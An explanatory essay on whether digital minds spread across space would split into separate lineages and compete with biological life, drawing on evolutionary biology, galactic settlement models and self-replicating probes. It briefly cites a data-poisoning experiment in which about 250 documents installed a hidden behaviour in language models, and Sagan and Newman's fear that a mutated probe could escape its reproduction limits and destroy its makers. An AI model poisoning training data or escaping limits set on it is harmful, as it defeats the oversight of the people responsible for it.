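# Would digital minds that evolve apart become separate lineages, and would they compete with biological life?

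## What isolation and competition mean for minds that can be copied

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. Whoever controls the hardware can copy, pause, edit or transmit it. AI models already have family trees. Gilestro (2026) notes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, and that most models in such repositories derive from a few originals.

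One conjecture is that, in the long run, digital minds would split into isolated lineages if they were spread over space and time, communicated little and had their own means of copying. A lineage here is a line of systems in which each inherits from earlier ones by copying, further training or design. The second part of the conjecture is that digital minds would compete with humans and other living things as species do in ecology, with a superior competitor displacing an inferior one.

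### Two claims that can come apart

Ecologists classify relations between populations by how each affects the other's growth. In competition, each population limits the other's numbers because both use the same scarce resource. When two populations depend so heavily on the same limited resource that one disappears, ecologists call it competitive exclusion. In predation, one population grows by consuming members of the other. In mutualism, each helps the other reproduce. A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on, and the more two populations' niches overlap, the more they compete.

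Isolated lineages need not compete. *The Limits to AIs*, an online commentary, contrasts the extinct hominins, whose niche overlapped heavily with that of our ancestors, with chimpanzees and bonobos, which it describes as never in direct competition with us. Chimpanzees and bonobos do keep only a small foothold in African forests, so a species can apparently fare badly beside humans even when they don't want its niche. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with emulating brains in software, suggests that a wholly virtual society of digital minds might have little reason to control natural processes outside its own hardware. Such a society would still need electricity and physical space for its machines.

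Digital minds can compete without being isolated from each other. Two versions of one model compete for the same processors even if their maker could still combine them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines in space to compete increasingly by making finer use of matter and room already occupied. This applies whether or not the machines can still share designs.

Humans and software are reproductively isolated from the start, since they have never been able to combine what they inherit into offspring. Digital minds could therefore compete with biological life whether or not they split into separate lineages. A split would change how many populations are involved. Several digital populations with different needs might compete mostly with one another, or only some of them might want what living things want.

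### What fills the roles in natural selection

Isolation and competition are both concepts from evolutionary biology, so the first question is whether software populations can evolve by natural selection at all. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known summary of the conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents two of his versions. Both require that individuals differ and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The 1970 version adds that fitness itself must be heritable, while the 1978 version requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that vary. The later wording is safer because, as *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) explains, a population can evolve without fitness being heritable. If tall individuals have more children and height is heritable, average height rises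 in the next generation, even if height brings no advantage from then on.

For software, variation means differences in code, training data or weights, the numbers a neural network acquires in training. Heredity occurs through copying files, training a new system on an older one's output, and design. Differential reproduction means that some systems run in more copies, or on more hardware, than others. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models differential reproduction by defining a program's fitness as the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to its descendants.

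Godfrey-Smith argues that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, so human choice does not take such a population out of natural selection. Variation need not be random either, and can even be directed towards what is useful, though selection then explains less of the result. Heredity can also be loose, since parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

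One of his problem cases applies closely to software. Suppose every individual splits into two copies of itself, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so the types do not differ under Lewontin's later wording. But after ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. A definition of fitness for digital minds therefore has to count copies per unit of time.

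### How one population becomes two

Biologists commonly treat speciation as the evolution of barriers to gene exchange (Edwards, Hopkins and Mallet, 2020, *Speciation*). Some barriers, such as differences in habitat or breeding season, act before fertilization. Others act afterwards, when the hybrid dies or is sterile.

Separate lineages usually begin when populations stop mixing. The populations then diverge through drift, which is random change in what a population inherits because each generation is a finite sample of the last. Gilestro compares drift to the way rare surnames die out in small villages, and he reproduced it in software. He trained an image-generating network on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, trained a fresh copy on the first network's drawings, and kept repeating this. After fifteen generations, the network drew only one kind. When he mixed in about 10% real digits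 at each generation, all thirty survived. Two lineages that lose different things by chance will differ even in identical surroundings, and different surroundings add to the effect. *Spatially Heterogeneous Environmental Selection Strengthens Evolution of Reproductively Isolated Populations* reports this effect of different surroundings in a model.

Differences alone do not prevent mixing, however. Darwin could not see how selection would make hybrids sterile without first producing sterile individuals within one of the parent populations. William Bateson, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller each found the same solution, which needs only two genes. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* describes a common ancestor that carries the variants *a* and *b*. One population replaces *a* with *A* and becomes *Ab*. The other replaces *b* with *B* and becomes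 *aB*. Each new variant works with the genes in its own population, but a hybrid can inherit both *A* and *B*, which have never occurred together before and may be incompatible.

For example, an ancestral software system might have one module that writes plain records and another that can read both plain and compressed ones. In one lineage, the writer switches to compressed records, which the reader can still handle. In the other, someone trims the reader to handle only plain records, because it never receives any other kind. Both lineages work, but a system that combines the new writer with the trimmed reader fails because the reader can't handle compressed records. The opposite combination, the old writer with the old reader, works because it is the ancestral system. This illustrates Muller's point, confirmed by Orr (1995) in *The Population Genetics of Speciation*, that such incompatibilities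 must at first be asymmetric.

Orr's main result is that the probability of speciation rises at least as fast as the square of the time since separation. If any untested pair of variants might clash, the number of possible clashes between two lineages that differ by K changes grows as K(K − 1), roughly the square of K. Going from 10 changes to 20 multiplies that number by a little over four. *Maximization through optimization* cites evidence of this snowball effect in fruit flies and tomatoes. It also cites a re-analysis that gives reason for caution, because some of the differences between species were already present as variation in their ancestors.

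Theorists disagree about whether small populations split into separate species sooner. In a model by Orr and Orr, population size made no difference when the incompatible changes were neutral, and larger populations needed fewer changes to split when the changes were beneficial. *Genetic drift promotes and recombination hinders speciation on holey fitness landscapes* argues that small populations do split sooner. It attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's assumption that any new change has a fixed chance of being incompatible, which rules out populations evolving to be more or less tolerant of changes. It is therefore unclear whether digital minds would split faster in a few large groups or many small ones.

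### How much contact holds lineages together

Migration, which biologists call gene flow, is the movement of heritable material from one population into another, and it works against divergence. Between digital minds, the material could be code, weights, training data or conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing the same thing, such as answering "yes/no" rather than "1/2".

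The geneticist Sewall Wright used his island model to work out how much migration is enough to keep populations from diverging. The model has very many islands of equal size, each receiving m migrants a generation from a common pool. The index F<sub>ST</sub> measures how much the islands differ, from 0, when all have the same mix of variants, to 1, when each has only one variant. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) gives the index as about 1/(4m + 1) for organisms with two copies of every gene. For haploid organisms, which have one copy of each gene and are a closer match for a file, it is about 1/(2m + 1).

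The haploid formula follows from tracing the ancestry of two inhabitants of one island backwards. In any generation, the chance that they had the same parent is 1/N, and the chance that one or the other came from outside is about 2m/N. The probability that their lines meet in a shared local ancestor before either leaves the island is therefore 1/N divided by (1/N + 2m/N). The population size N cancels out, leaving 1/(2m + 1).

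| Migrants per generation (m) | Differentiation index, 1/(2m + 1) | Share of the common pool's diversity an island keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten generations) | 0.83 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% |

The index therefore depends on the number of migrants, not their share of the population. Ten arrivals are 5% of an island of two hundred and 0.0005% of an island of two million, but they hold both islands at the same index because the larger one drifts more slowly, which offsets its smaller share of migrants. Gilestro derives the same rule for a model retrained on its parent's output, with verified real examples in place of migrants. He connects it with a data-poisoning experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on about twenty times more data than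 the smallest.

If one migrant per generation is enough to keep populations from diverging much, digital minds would drift apart only if they communicated very little. But the rule applies only when migrants are a minority, up to a migration rate of roughly 10% according to Whitlock and McCauley. It also assumes that islands are the same size, that migrants come equally from all of them, and that there is no selection. When migrants come only from neighbouring islands, the same number of them leaves populations substantially more different from each other, and when migration is low, selection can easily outweigh it.

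The rule also concerns overall diversity and does not protect any particular rare trait. Gilestro calculates that a variant with frequency p appears at least once among m arrivals with probability 1 − e<sup>−mp</sup>. If one example in ten thousand contains a skill, about ten thousand arrivals a generation give only a 63% chance that the skill appears at least once.

The index describes an equilibrium, and Whitlock and McCauley give a formula for how long a population takes to get halfway to it. With one migrant per generation, a population of 1,000 needs about 280 generations and a population of a million needs about 280,000. Large populations that separated recently will therefore look alike for a long time, however much contact they have now. Whitlock and McCauley also distinguish travel from gene flow, because a migrant contributes to gene flow only if it breeds. For digital minds, a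 message counts as travel rather than gene flow if nobody builds it into a successor.

### Where software departs from the biological pattern

Genes pass to offspring with small random errors, while a file can be copied any number of times without error. Exact copying removes one source of variation, but drift can still occur because chance can affect which variants are copied. Exact copying also makes archives possible. A biological population that never recombines permanently loses a useful variant once it disappears from every individual, but a digital lineage can recover one from an old version it has kept.

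Digital minds can also pass on what they learned. Biologists rejected Lamarck's idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired, but Gilestro remarks that a weight file makes such inheritance trivial. Separated groups could therefore diverge as fast as they learn, without waiting for mutations.

Deliberate redesign departs further from biological evolution. Harris points out that biological mutations are small, random and approximately reversible, while an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. He replaces mutation with a branching tree of programs in which no program recurs. Average fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero, since a successful program may design poor successors. But if fitness has an upper bound and every program has the same fixed chance of leaving a "locked" exact copy of itself, fitness converges on the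 highest reachable value. Exact copying restores some of the heredity that redesign removes. The model leaves out communication between AIs, so it does not address migration. Redesign could hinder migration by making two lineages incompatible in one generation, or help it, since an engineer who notices that one lineage cannot read the other's records can write a converter.

Finally, digital minds can inherit material from unrelated lineages. Distantly related bacteria also exchange genes, but animals seldom do. Developers already train models on the output of unrelated models and copy code from anywhere. In *Envisioning Artificial Life*, the economist Robin Hanson expects something closer to one civilization-wide species than to separate lineages, because artificial designs draw on a much wider range of earlier designs than biological ones do. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he adds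 that easier communication pushes towards a single culture, and that strict human control might keep digital minds from forming cultures of their own. He allows that variety could arise if different groups manage the transition to digital minds differently. His expectation and the conjecture start from opposite premises about how easily minds can communicate, so his expectation could hold for minds on a single planet and the conjecture for minds scattered between stars.

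### A test to use in place of "species"

The word "species" fits digital minds only loosely. The usual biological definition depends on interbreeding, but software lineages can exchange traits in several ways, which can stop working at different times. Two models might be impossible to merge by averaging their weights and still learn easily from each other's output. A family tree is no better for classifying models when they include parts from other lineages.

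It is more useful to ask whether two lineages can still exchange working parts. To test this, a researcher would transfer a module, a set of weights or a body of training data from one lineage to the other, then check whether the recipient gains the new ability and keeps its old ones. The test has to run in both directions because of the asymmetry Muller saw. The researcher also has to state how much repair is allowed, since a converter might rescue a combination that fails at first. Experiments on merged language models already measure something close to this. In Gilestro's experiments, the failures came from conflicting conventions, not from how far the parent models had diverged.

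Separation between two groups of digital minds will often be a matter of degree, and it may exist for one route of exchange but not another. It differs from reproductive isolation, in which two lineages can no longer combine what they inherit into working offspring. Groups that have sent each other nothing for centuries are certainly separate, but they are reproductively isolated only if attempts to combine their parts would fail.

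## Settlements separated by light-years

The conjecture starts from digital minds that are spread out and communicate little, and space travel is the most obvious way for that to happen. No signal can travel faster than light, and *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives about 100,000 years as the time a signal needs to cross the Galaxy. Software is also much easier to send than bodies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that estimates of the information in a human brain run to hundreds of terabytes, while DNA can store hundreds of petabytes per gram. One gram could therefore carry roughly a thousand minds.

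### Why one culture would not hold together

Much of the work on distant settlements comes from astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence and need to know whether a civilization spread over many stars would behave as one. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, argue that it would not. They say a culture depends on coordination and collective action, which become harder as messages take longer to arrive and the threat of force becomes remote. In their view, coordination fails once light takes a substantial part of a lifetime to travel between colonies, or much longer than cultures take to change. The colonies then have in common only what comes from their shared origin. Wright and colleagues call such a group of colonies a supercivilization, and they expect that no ruler's power would extend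 beyond one "light-lifetime", the distance light travels in a lifetime.

Wright and colleagues criticize the assumption that all members of a species will behave alike, which they call the monocultural fallacy. People often explain the absence of alien visitors by supposing that aliens dislike travel or destroy themselves. Michael Hart objected in 1975 that such an explanation has to hold for every alien species at every stage of its history. Wright and colleagues apply his objection to groups within a single species. European culture before the fifteenth century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but small groups of Europeans crossed it anyway. A forecast that digital minds will all stay in touch, or that they will all fall silent, likewise has to hold for every settlement.

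The evidence for the argument is historical analogy. European colonies developed their own cultures despite regular shipping, and the early hominid groups that walked out of Africa had only word of mouth to connect them. Both examples support the idea that separated cultures diverge, but neither separation produced reproductive isolation among living humans. Colonists could still have children with the people they had left behind and learn their languages. Digital minds might diverge further, because they can redesign the parts of themselves that stayed much the same in humans throughout those migrations.

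Distance also weakens the competition that the second half of the conjecture predicts. According to Wright and colleagues, stars are the resource that matters to a spreading civilization, and local shortages do not limit its overall growth until it has filled the galaxy. But stars drift, and each one comes within reach of new neighbours about every 100,000 years. Wright and colleagues calculate that, because of this drift, even ships no faster than today's probes could populate the galaxy in at most a billion years. Lineages that had diverged far apart could later become neighbours and compete for the same stars.

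In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, Forgan (2016) used a simple simulation to estimate how many separate groups of civilizations would form. He scattered civilizations over a ring of the Galaxy, gave each a random starting date and lifetime, and grouped a civilization with an earlier one if the earlier one's signal could have reached it before it emerged. Most settings produced several groups, which he calls cliques. A single group formed only when there were many civilizations, they lasted several million years on average, and they emerged at most a few million years apart. One ancient, long-lived civilization was not enough to unite the rest. In an earlier model, from *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), no single culture dominated, whether the Galaxy was crowded or nearly empty.

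Forgan's civilizations arise independently, but settlements from one planet would start as one group, with the same designs and file formats, and would have to drift apart. Forgan also allows that cliques may merge after they meet. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) describes a scenario in which the first society's protocols lock in and every later society conforms to them, even if nobody travels. A common protocol is much less than a common culture, but it would still let lineages exchange parts.

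The argument from delay also depends on how quickly the minds change. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, doubts that a federation could govern across interstellar distances, but thinks that cultures lasting hundreds of thousands or millions of years could form a community spanning a galaxy, and perhaps the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A culture that changes slowly enough will still be the same culture when it receives an answer that took 200,000 years.

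### The limit that cosmic expansion sets

The delay between distant galaxies can become infinite. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves today will never reach galaxies more than about 16.6 billion light-years away. Distances here are measured on a map that expands with the universe. Olson treats this figure, R<sub>max</sub>, as a limit on total travel. A signal that covers a distance R uses up R of that limit. A ship that covers the same distance at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v, because that is how far light could have gone in the same time.

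Suppose that a ship founds a colony at distance R, and that the colony and the home galaxy then take turns to send n signals. The farthest colony for which this is possible uses the whole budget:

R/v + nR = R<sub>max</sub>, which gives R<sub>n</sub> = vR<sub>max</sub>/(1 + vn).

With n = 0, the formula gives the outer edge of the civilization, vR<sub>max</sub>. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the final volume within R<sub>n</sub> is 1/(1 + vn)<sup>3</sup>. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, settlements in about 30% of its final volume can ever signal home (1/1.5<sup>3</sup>), and those in 12.5% of it can also get a reply (1/2<sup>3</sup>).

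| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Can signal home | Can also get a reply | Can also answer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 58% | 46% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 5% | 2% |

A civilization that wants territory has a strong reason to choose the higher speeds. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes probes at 0.9 of light speed, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, and a probe at 0.1 of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can. Faster expansion increases the number of settled galaxies that can send messages home, but the region beyond them, from which no message can reach home, grows faster.

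Olson's limit applies to two-way communication, and one-way signals from home can reach further. Suppose ships travelling at half the speed of light settle a galaxy 7 billion light-years away. The voyage uses 14 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years in the budget, and the remaining 2.6 billion are too few for a signal to return home. But light travels twice as fast as the ships, so signals that leave home when between 7 billion and 9.6 billion light-years of the budget have gone will arrive after the colony is founded. The colony could therefore receive updates from home for a long time, although those at home would never learn whether anyone had used them.

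The limit still allows many exchanges with nearby galaxies. NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, is about 6 million light-years away, close enough for about 2,770 signals counting both directions, or nearly 1,400 questions with answers. Each crossing would take at least 6 million years. The total falls to about 1,510 signals for the nearest separate group of galaxies and around 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. Systems that gravity holds together have no such limit, because cosmic expansion does not pull them apart. The horizon would therefore separate groups of galaxies, but not minds within the Milky Way or the Local Group.

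These figures assume that the standard cosmology is right, that the frontier advances at a steady speed and that no other civilization blocks it. Olson also argues that a mind gathering resources only for its home galaxy would stop expanding at the silent region, because it gains nothing from colonies that cannot signal home. Expansion would continue if each settled galaxy had its own reasons for settling the next one, however much those reasons drifted. The most isolated settlements would then also have the goals that depended least on home.

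### Delay for minds that think faster

Minds that think faster than humans would face the same difficulty over much shorter distances. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human brains, or ems, that experience time up to a thousand times faster than humans do. At that speed, a signal's 2.56-second round trip to the Moon would seem to take about 43 minutes, and the 8.5-year round trip to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, would seem to take about 8,500 years. At a million times human speed, according to Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, minds could hold something like a telephone conversation only within about 300 metres of each other, and a message to the other side of the Earth and back would seem to take three days.

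An online essay, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, generalizes this by dividing the delay in communication by the time one basic step of thought takes, about a millisecond for a neuron. When messengers took months to cross a continent, this ratio was above a billion, and languages and cultures split because new ideas arose locally far faster than they could spread. Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the ratio is in the hundreds, and cultures are beginning to converge, according to the essay. Minds a million times faster would raise the ratio on Earth to about 100 million, which the essay compares to the time before the telegraph. If this is right, digital minds could diverge without leaving the planet, and Hanson's expectation of a single culture would hold only if they ran slowly enough.

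Several readers of the essay objected to the rule's assumption that patience is fixed. One pointed out that an AI whose goals involve distant places can wait. In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and an em can change speed by changing hardware. A mind that expects a message in eight years could therefore slow down or pause until it arrives. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a similar effect from relativity, in which travellers close to the speed of light could visit the centre of the Galaxy and return only a few decades older. Digital minds could shorten the wait they experience without the fuel needed to reach such speeds.

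However, pausing helps only the mind that pauses, because everyone else keeps changing. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggests that a digital economy might double every few months or faster. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about 130,000-fold while one message went to Proxima Centauri and back. A group that slowed down to stay in step with a distant partner would soon be tiny compared with neighbours that had not. The separation of lineages therefore depends much more on how much changes while a message is on its way than on how long the wait feels.

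The essay concludes that fast minds would turn inward and leave distant stars alone, because the faster they think, the further off those stars seem. If every fast mind did so, the scattered settlements of the conjecture would never exist. But assuming that they all would is another case of the monocultural fallacy. As several of the essay's readers replied, a few minds that want to expand are enough to found such settlements.

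### Why delay alone does not isolate

Suppose that home transmits an update every day to a settlement at Proxima Centauri. The first takes a little over four years to arrive, and after that one arrives every day. The island model includes the number of migrants per generation but not their travel time, so a steady stream of old updates can still limit overall divergence, provided that the settlement builds them into its successors. The settlement always sees home as it was four years ago, but this lag stays constant, whereas two populations that don't communicate move further apart every year.

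The required stream of updates is larger for fast minds. If a settlement builds a new generation of minds every week, one migrant per generation means adopting one update a week.

An old update also has to work when it arrives. Changes at home cause little trouble, since each update builds on earlier ones that have already arrived. Changes in the settlement are harder to handle, because home's latest news of the settlement is more than four years old when it sends an update, and the update takes just as long to arrive. The update therefore can't account for the settlement's last 8.5 years of changes. For settlements on opposite sides of the Galaxy, the gap is about 200,000 years. One reader of the essay on subjective time sees an early form of this problem in electronic trading, where conditions change so fast that machines more than a few kilometres apart cannot usefully inform each other.

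Software offers a remedy that organisms lack. The settlement can keep an unaltered copy of home's system next to its own, apply every update to that copy, and then copy the changes it wants into its own system. Programmers who maintain a modified version of someone else's program already work like this. This takes more work as the two versions diverge, and the settlement may eventually decide that the updates are no longer worth the effort. Rapid local change would then have isolated the settlement, even though it still received signals from home.

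Limited bandwidth and power could also reduce the flow of information between settlements. A mind of 100 terabytes takes about nine days to send at a gigabit per second and about 25 years at a megabit per second, and the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. But updates can be far smaller than whole minds. The newsletter Import AI (2024) described a test in which the group Nous Research trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters across many processors. The method needed 857 times less bandwidth than the usual one, and the model scored about as well as one trained normally. This suggests that a low-bandwidth link can be enough to keep separated copies synchronized, although the test did not involve delays of years.

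Distrust is harder to overcome with engineering. In Hanson's scenario, most ems fear that stolen copies of them could be tortured or enslaved, so they would hesitate to transmit themselves to a place they could not check. The receiving settlement would also have reason to be cautious, because running a stranger's code gives the stranger some control over the machine. A digital signature can confirm who sent an update, but not that the sender still wishes the recipient well after thousands of years of change. A careful settlement might therefore read everything it receives but run none of it, which would allow plenty of news from home but hardly any gene flow.

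Only one of these barriers, the causal horizon, is strictly a matter of physics, and it does not operate inside a galaxy. Within the Milky Way, isolation would depend mostly on how fast the settlements redesigned themselves and what code they were willing to run. The first part of the conjecture is therefore less certain than it might seem from the distances alone, but it is still plausible, since rapid redesign and suspicion of foreign code are both easy to imagine.

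### Copies that coordinate without messages

Digital minds might also stay coordinated without exchanging signals. Two copies of a program that uses no random numbers will produce the same output from the same input, wherever they run. A mind that knows it has a copy elsewhere can therefore predict the copy's decision by making its own.

Suppose two copies of a digital mind separate without agreeing on what to do if their link fails. If it does fail, each must choose a radio frequency and a date for trying again. They have the same star catalogue, reason in the same way, and know that they face the same problem, so both make the same choice as long as they use only what both knew when they separated. If one copy later finds that its own star drowns out that frequency, it has a good reason to change, but the other cannot know this. The first copy must then keep using the noisy frequency or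 give up the coordination.

Copies in different positions could instead simulate each other. A settlement could carry an archived version of the minds that govern home, give it the latest news and see what it decides. Home could do the same with the settlement's leaders. The forecasts would be good until the originals changed in ways the archived versions did not capture. Each side could send newer versions, but they would arrive out of date by the time they took to travel.

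In both cases, the minds stay predictable only to the extent that they keep some part of themselves fixed. Error correction might protect that part from accidental change, but the minds would also have to refrain from improving it, and rivals without this restriction might adapt faster. Two copies could also coordinate perfectly for a million years by predicting each other and never benefit from anything the other had invented, so this kind of coordination cannot replace migration.

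An agreement between the copies could still help keep migration possible. They might agree to fix only an interface, such as the format of messages and the rules for attaching a new module, and change everything else freely. If each could rely on the other to keep to the interface, much as in the scenario of locked-in galactic protocols, a module from one lineage would still have a chance of working in the other. But nobody could enforce the agreement across light-years. A settlement that found a better format would have to weigh it against the value of what still arrived in the old one. If little of use was arriving, the settlement would have no reason to keep the old format, and it might then be unable to load the next useful module from home.

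## Self-replicating probes and copying errors

The settlements described in the last section could grow different from home even if every mind in them copied itself perfectly. Copying can also go wrong, and astronomers have argued for decades about that possibility in self-replicating probes, robotic spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at other stars.

### A machine that builds its successor

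Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, traces the idea of such probes to papers that Robert Freitas and Frank Tipler published in 1980. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, outlines the design. A rocket carries a computer with human-level intelligence that can copy itself and its programs. Present rockets would need 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. On arrival, the probe would make several copies of itself from asteroid material and send them to other stars. Tipler estimates that every star system in the Galaxy would have a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million if the rockets reached a tenth of the speed of light. His estimate in 1980 was under 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015). These periods are all short compared with the age of the Galaxy, so Tipler concludes from the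 absence of probes that nobody else is out there. Much of the work on copying errors in probes comes from people who want to know whether such errors could explain the absence instead.

The design is based on John von Neumann's universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine for which it has instructions. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write this as I<sub>b</sub> + M<sub>a</sub> → M<sub>b</sub>, meaning that machine *a*, given the instructions for *b*, produces *b*. If *a* has the instructions for itself, it produces another *a*, which needs its own copy of the instructions to replicate in turn. A probe therefore passes on both a file and a body built from that file, and errors can occur in copying the file or building the body.

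In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman objected that no prudent civilization would build self-replicating probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarizes their argument that a mutated probe might destroy its makers, or escape the limits on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into probes. Tipler answers that the fear of losing control applies equally to biological descendants, who will not be *Homo sapiens* in the far future and may not be good by our standards. This is a reason to build probes anyway, but it doesn't suggest that they would stay the same. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) adds that a ban would be hard to maintain, because a few individuals in one civilization could eventually launch a fleet on their own.

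### Errors in the body

Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that construction errors would end every line of probes before it got far. He starts with living cells, whose ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of proteins themselves. Each generation of ribosomes therefore builds the next, and a faulty ribosome may build worse ones. Mathematical studies in the 1970s found two possible outcomes. If ribosomes are less accurate than a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. If they are more accurate, as they normally are in living cells, the error rate settles at a steady level.

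A probe's tools also have to make the next probe's tools, and they cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. Kowald stresses that this decline needs no damage to the software at all. He illustrates it with a toy model in which the quality of a probe after n generations is S(n) = q<sup>n</sup>, with q below 1. The time a probe needs to build its successor is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S<sub>d</sub>),

where k sets the overall pace and S<sub>d</sub> is the quality at which replication stops. He assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality, that replication stops at 10%, and that the first replication takes 500 years, a figure close to one that Freitas had proposed. The stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at 1% of light speed.

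Quality falls below 10% at the 45th generation, so the probes never get 225 light-years from home. They also slow down along the way, taking 29,000 years to travel the first 100 light-years and 114,000 years to travel the next 100.

These numbers follow from the formulas, but the formulas guarantee a breakdown for any q below 1, and the distance depends heavily on the assumed 5% loss per generation. Breakdown comes after ln S<sub>d</sub>/ln q generations. That is about 2,300 generations with a loss of 0.1% per generation and about 23,000 with a loss of 0.01%, enough to cross the whole Galaxy at 5 light-years per generation.

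Kowald argues that engineers would have no reason to build a probe accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, though he grants that they could, as cells do. Inspection takes time and equipment, so the design that replicates fastest is an inaccurate one. Even without errors, a probe would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, and Kowald puts the lifespan of intelligent beings at a few thousand years at most. Such beings would make probes only accurate enough to explore their own neighbourhood.

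This argument is much less convincing when the builders are digital minds. Kowald's first assumption is that biological beings have finite lives, but a digital mind could pause for 40,000 years and then collect the results. The argument also has to hold for every builder, because one patient society would be enough to fill the Galaxy. The model also gives all probes the same q. If some lines' instructions called for stricter inspection, those lines would last longer and leave more descendants, so selection could raise accuracy as the probes spread. Intact instructions also give each probe a fixed standard to measure its parts against. Its measuring instruments would wear out too, but it could recalibrate them against something constant, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom.

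Even if Kowald is right, his probes would stop working before they could become anything new. That is not the outcome the conjecture predicts, because two lineages can split only through changes that both survive.

### Errors in the file

Some years before Kowald's paper, Wiley argued in reply to Sagan and Newman that probes could copy themselves reliably. He took up Tipler's point that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for mutations. They could design a probe so that any mutated copy fails to start. A checksum might be enough. This is a short number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does. Wiley also pointed to ordinary computer memory, which leaks charge, so the computer has to keep rewriting every bit. Even so, hardly any errors go uncorrected in all the world's computers.

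Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star. A human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the Galaxy is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology.

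That estimate assumes that building a probe is no more error-prone than cell division, although a probe may have millions of parts to make and assemble. The consequences also differ, because a cancer normally dies with the patient, while a runaway probe could go on spreading. The example of computer memory is stronger, but it concerns only the file, and Kowald's probes fail with their software intact.

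A short calculation shows how well a probe could protect the file. Suppose it keeps three copies and compares them bit by bit at regular intervals, each time adopting the value that at least two copies share. Let p be the chance that a given bit in a given copy has gone wrong since the last check. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has a chance of 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p), or if all three are, which has a chance of p<sup>3</sup>. Together these come to

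3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>.

If p is one in a million, a vote among three copies fails about 3 times in a trillion, over 300,000 times less often than a single copy.

But a mind of 100 terabytes has 800 trillion bits, and with three copies, about 2,400 of them would still be wrong after each check. Keeping more copies soon removes the problem. The last column of the table is based on one check per generation for 20,000 generations, enough to cross the Galaxy in steps of 5 light-years.

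| Copies compared | Chance that a bit is wrong after the vote | Wrong bits expected in a 100-terabyte mind | Wrong bits expected after 20,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 800 million | 16 trillion |
| 3 | 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 2,400 | 48 million |
| 5 | 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.008 | 160 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 0.00000003 | 0.0006 |

Checking more often also reduces errors. If a probe with three copies checks them ten times as often, p becomes ten times smaller and each vote is a hundred times less likely to be wrong. There are ten times as many votes, so the errors per generation fall by a factor of ten.

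All of this depends on the copies failing independently. A fault in the copying program or a saboteur could change the same bit in every copy, and the vote would then preserve the error. Storing the copies far apart and checking them with different programs would reduce this danger, though it is hard to say by how much. But random copying errors alone need not make the files of two lineages diverge.

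### What perfect copying leaves free to change

The vote protects only the contents of the file, not how probes interpret them. Suppose that every probe carries an instruction to leave inhabited worlds alone. One probe finds microbes floating in a planet's clouds and decides that they count as inhabitants, while a probe at another star finds something similar and decides that they don't. Ten thousand years later, the two lineages still carry identical copies of the instruction but apply it differently.

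Learning causes a similar problem. If a probe stores what it learns or designs a better successor, error correction preserves the new memories or the new design just as it preserved the originals. The probes at each settled star may also descend from a single arriving probe, so whatever that probe had learned or decided would pass to all its descendants.

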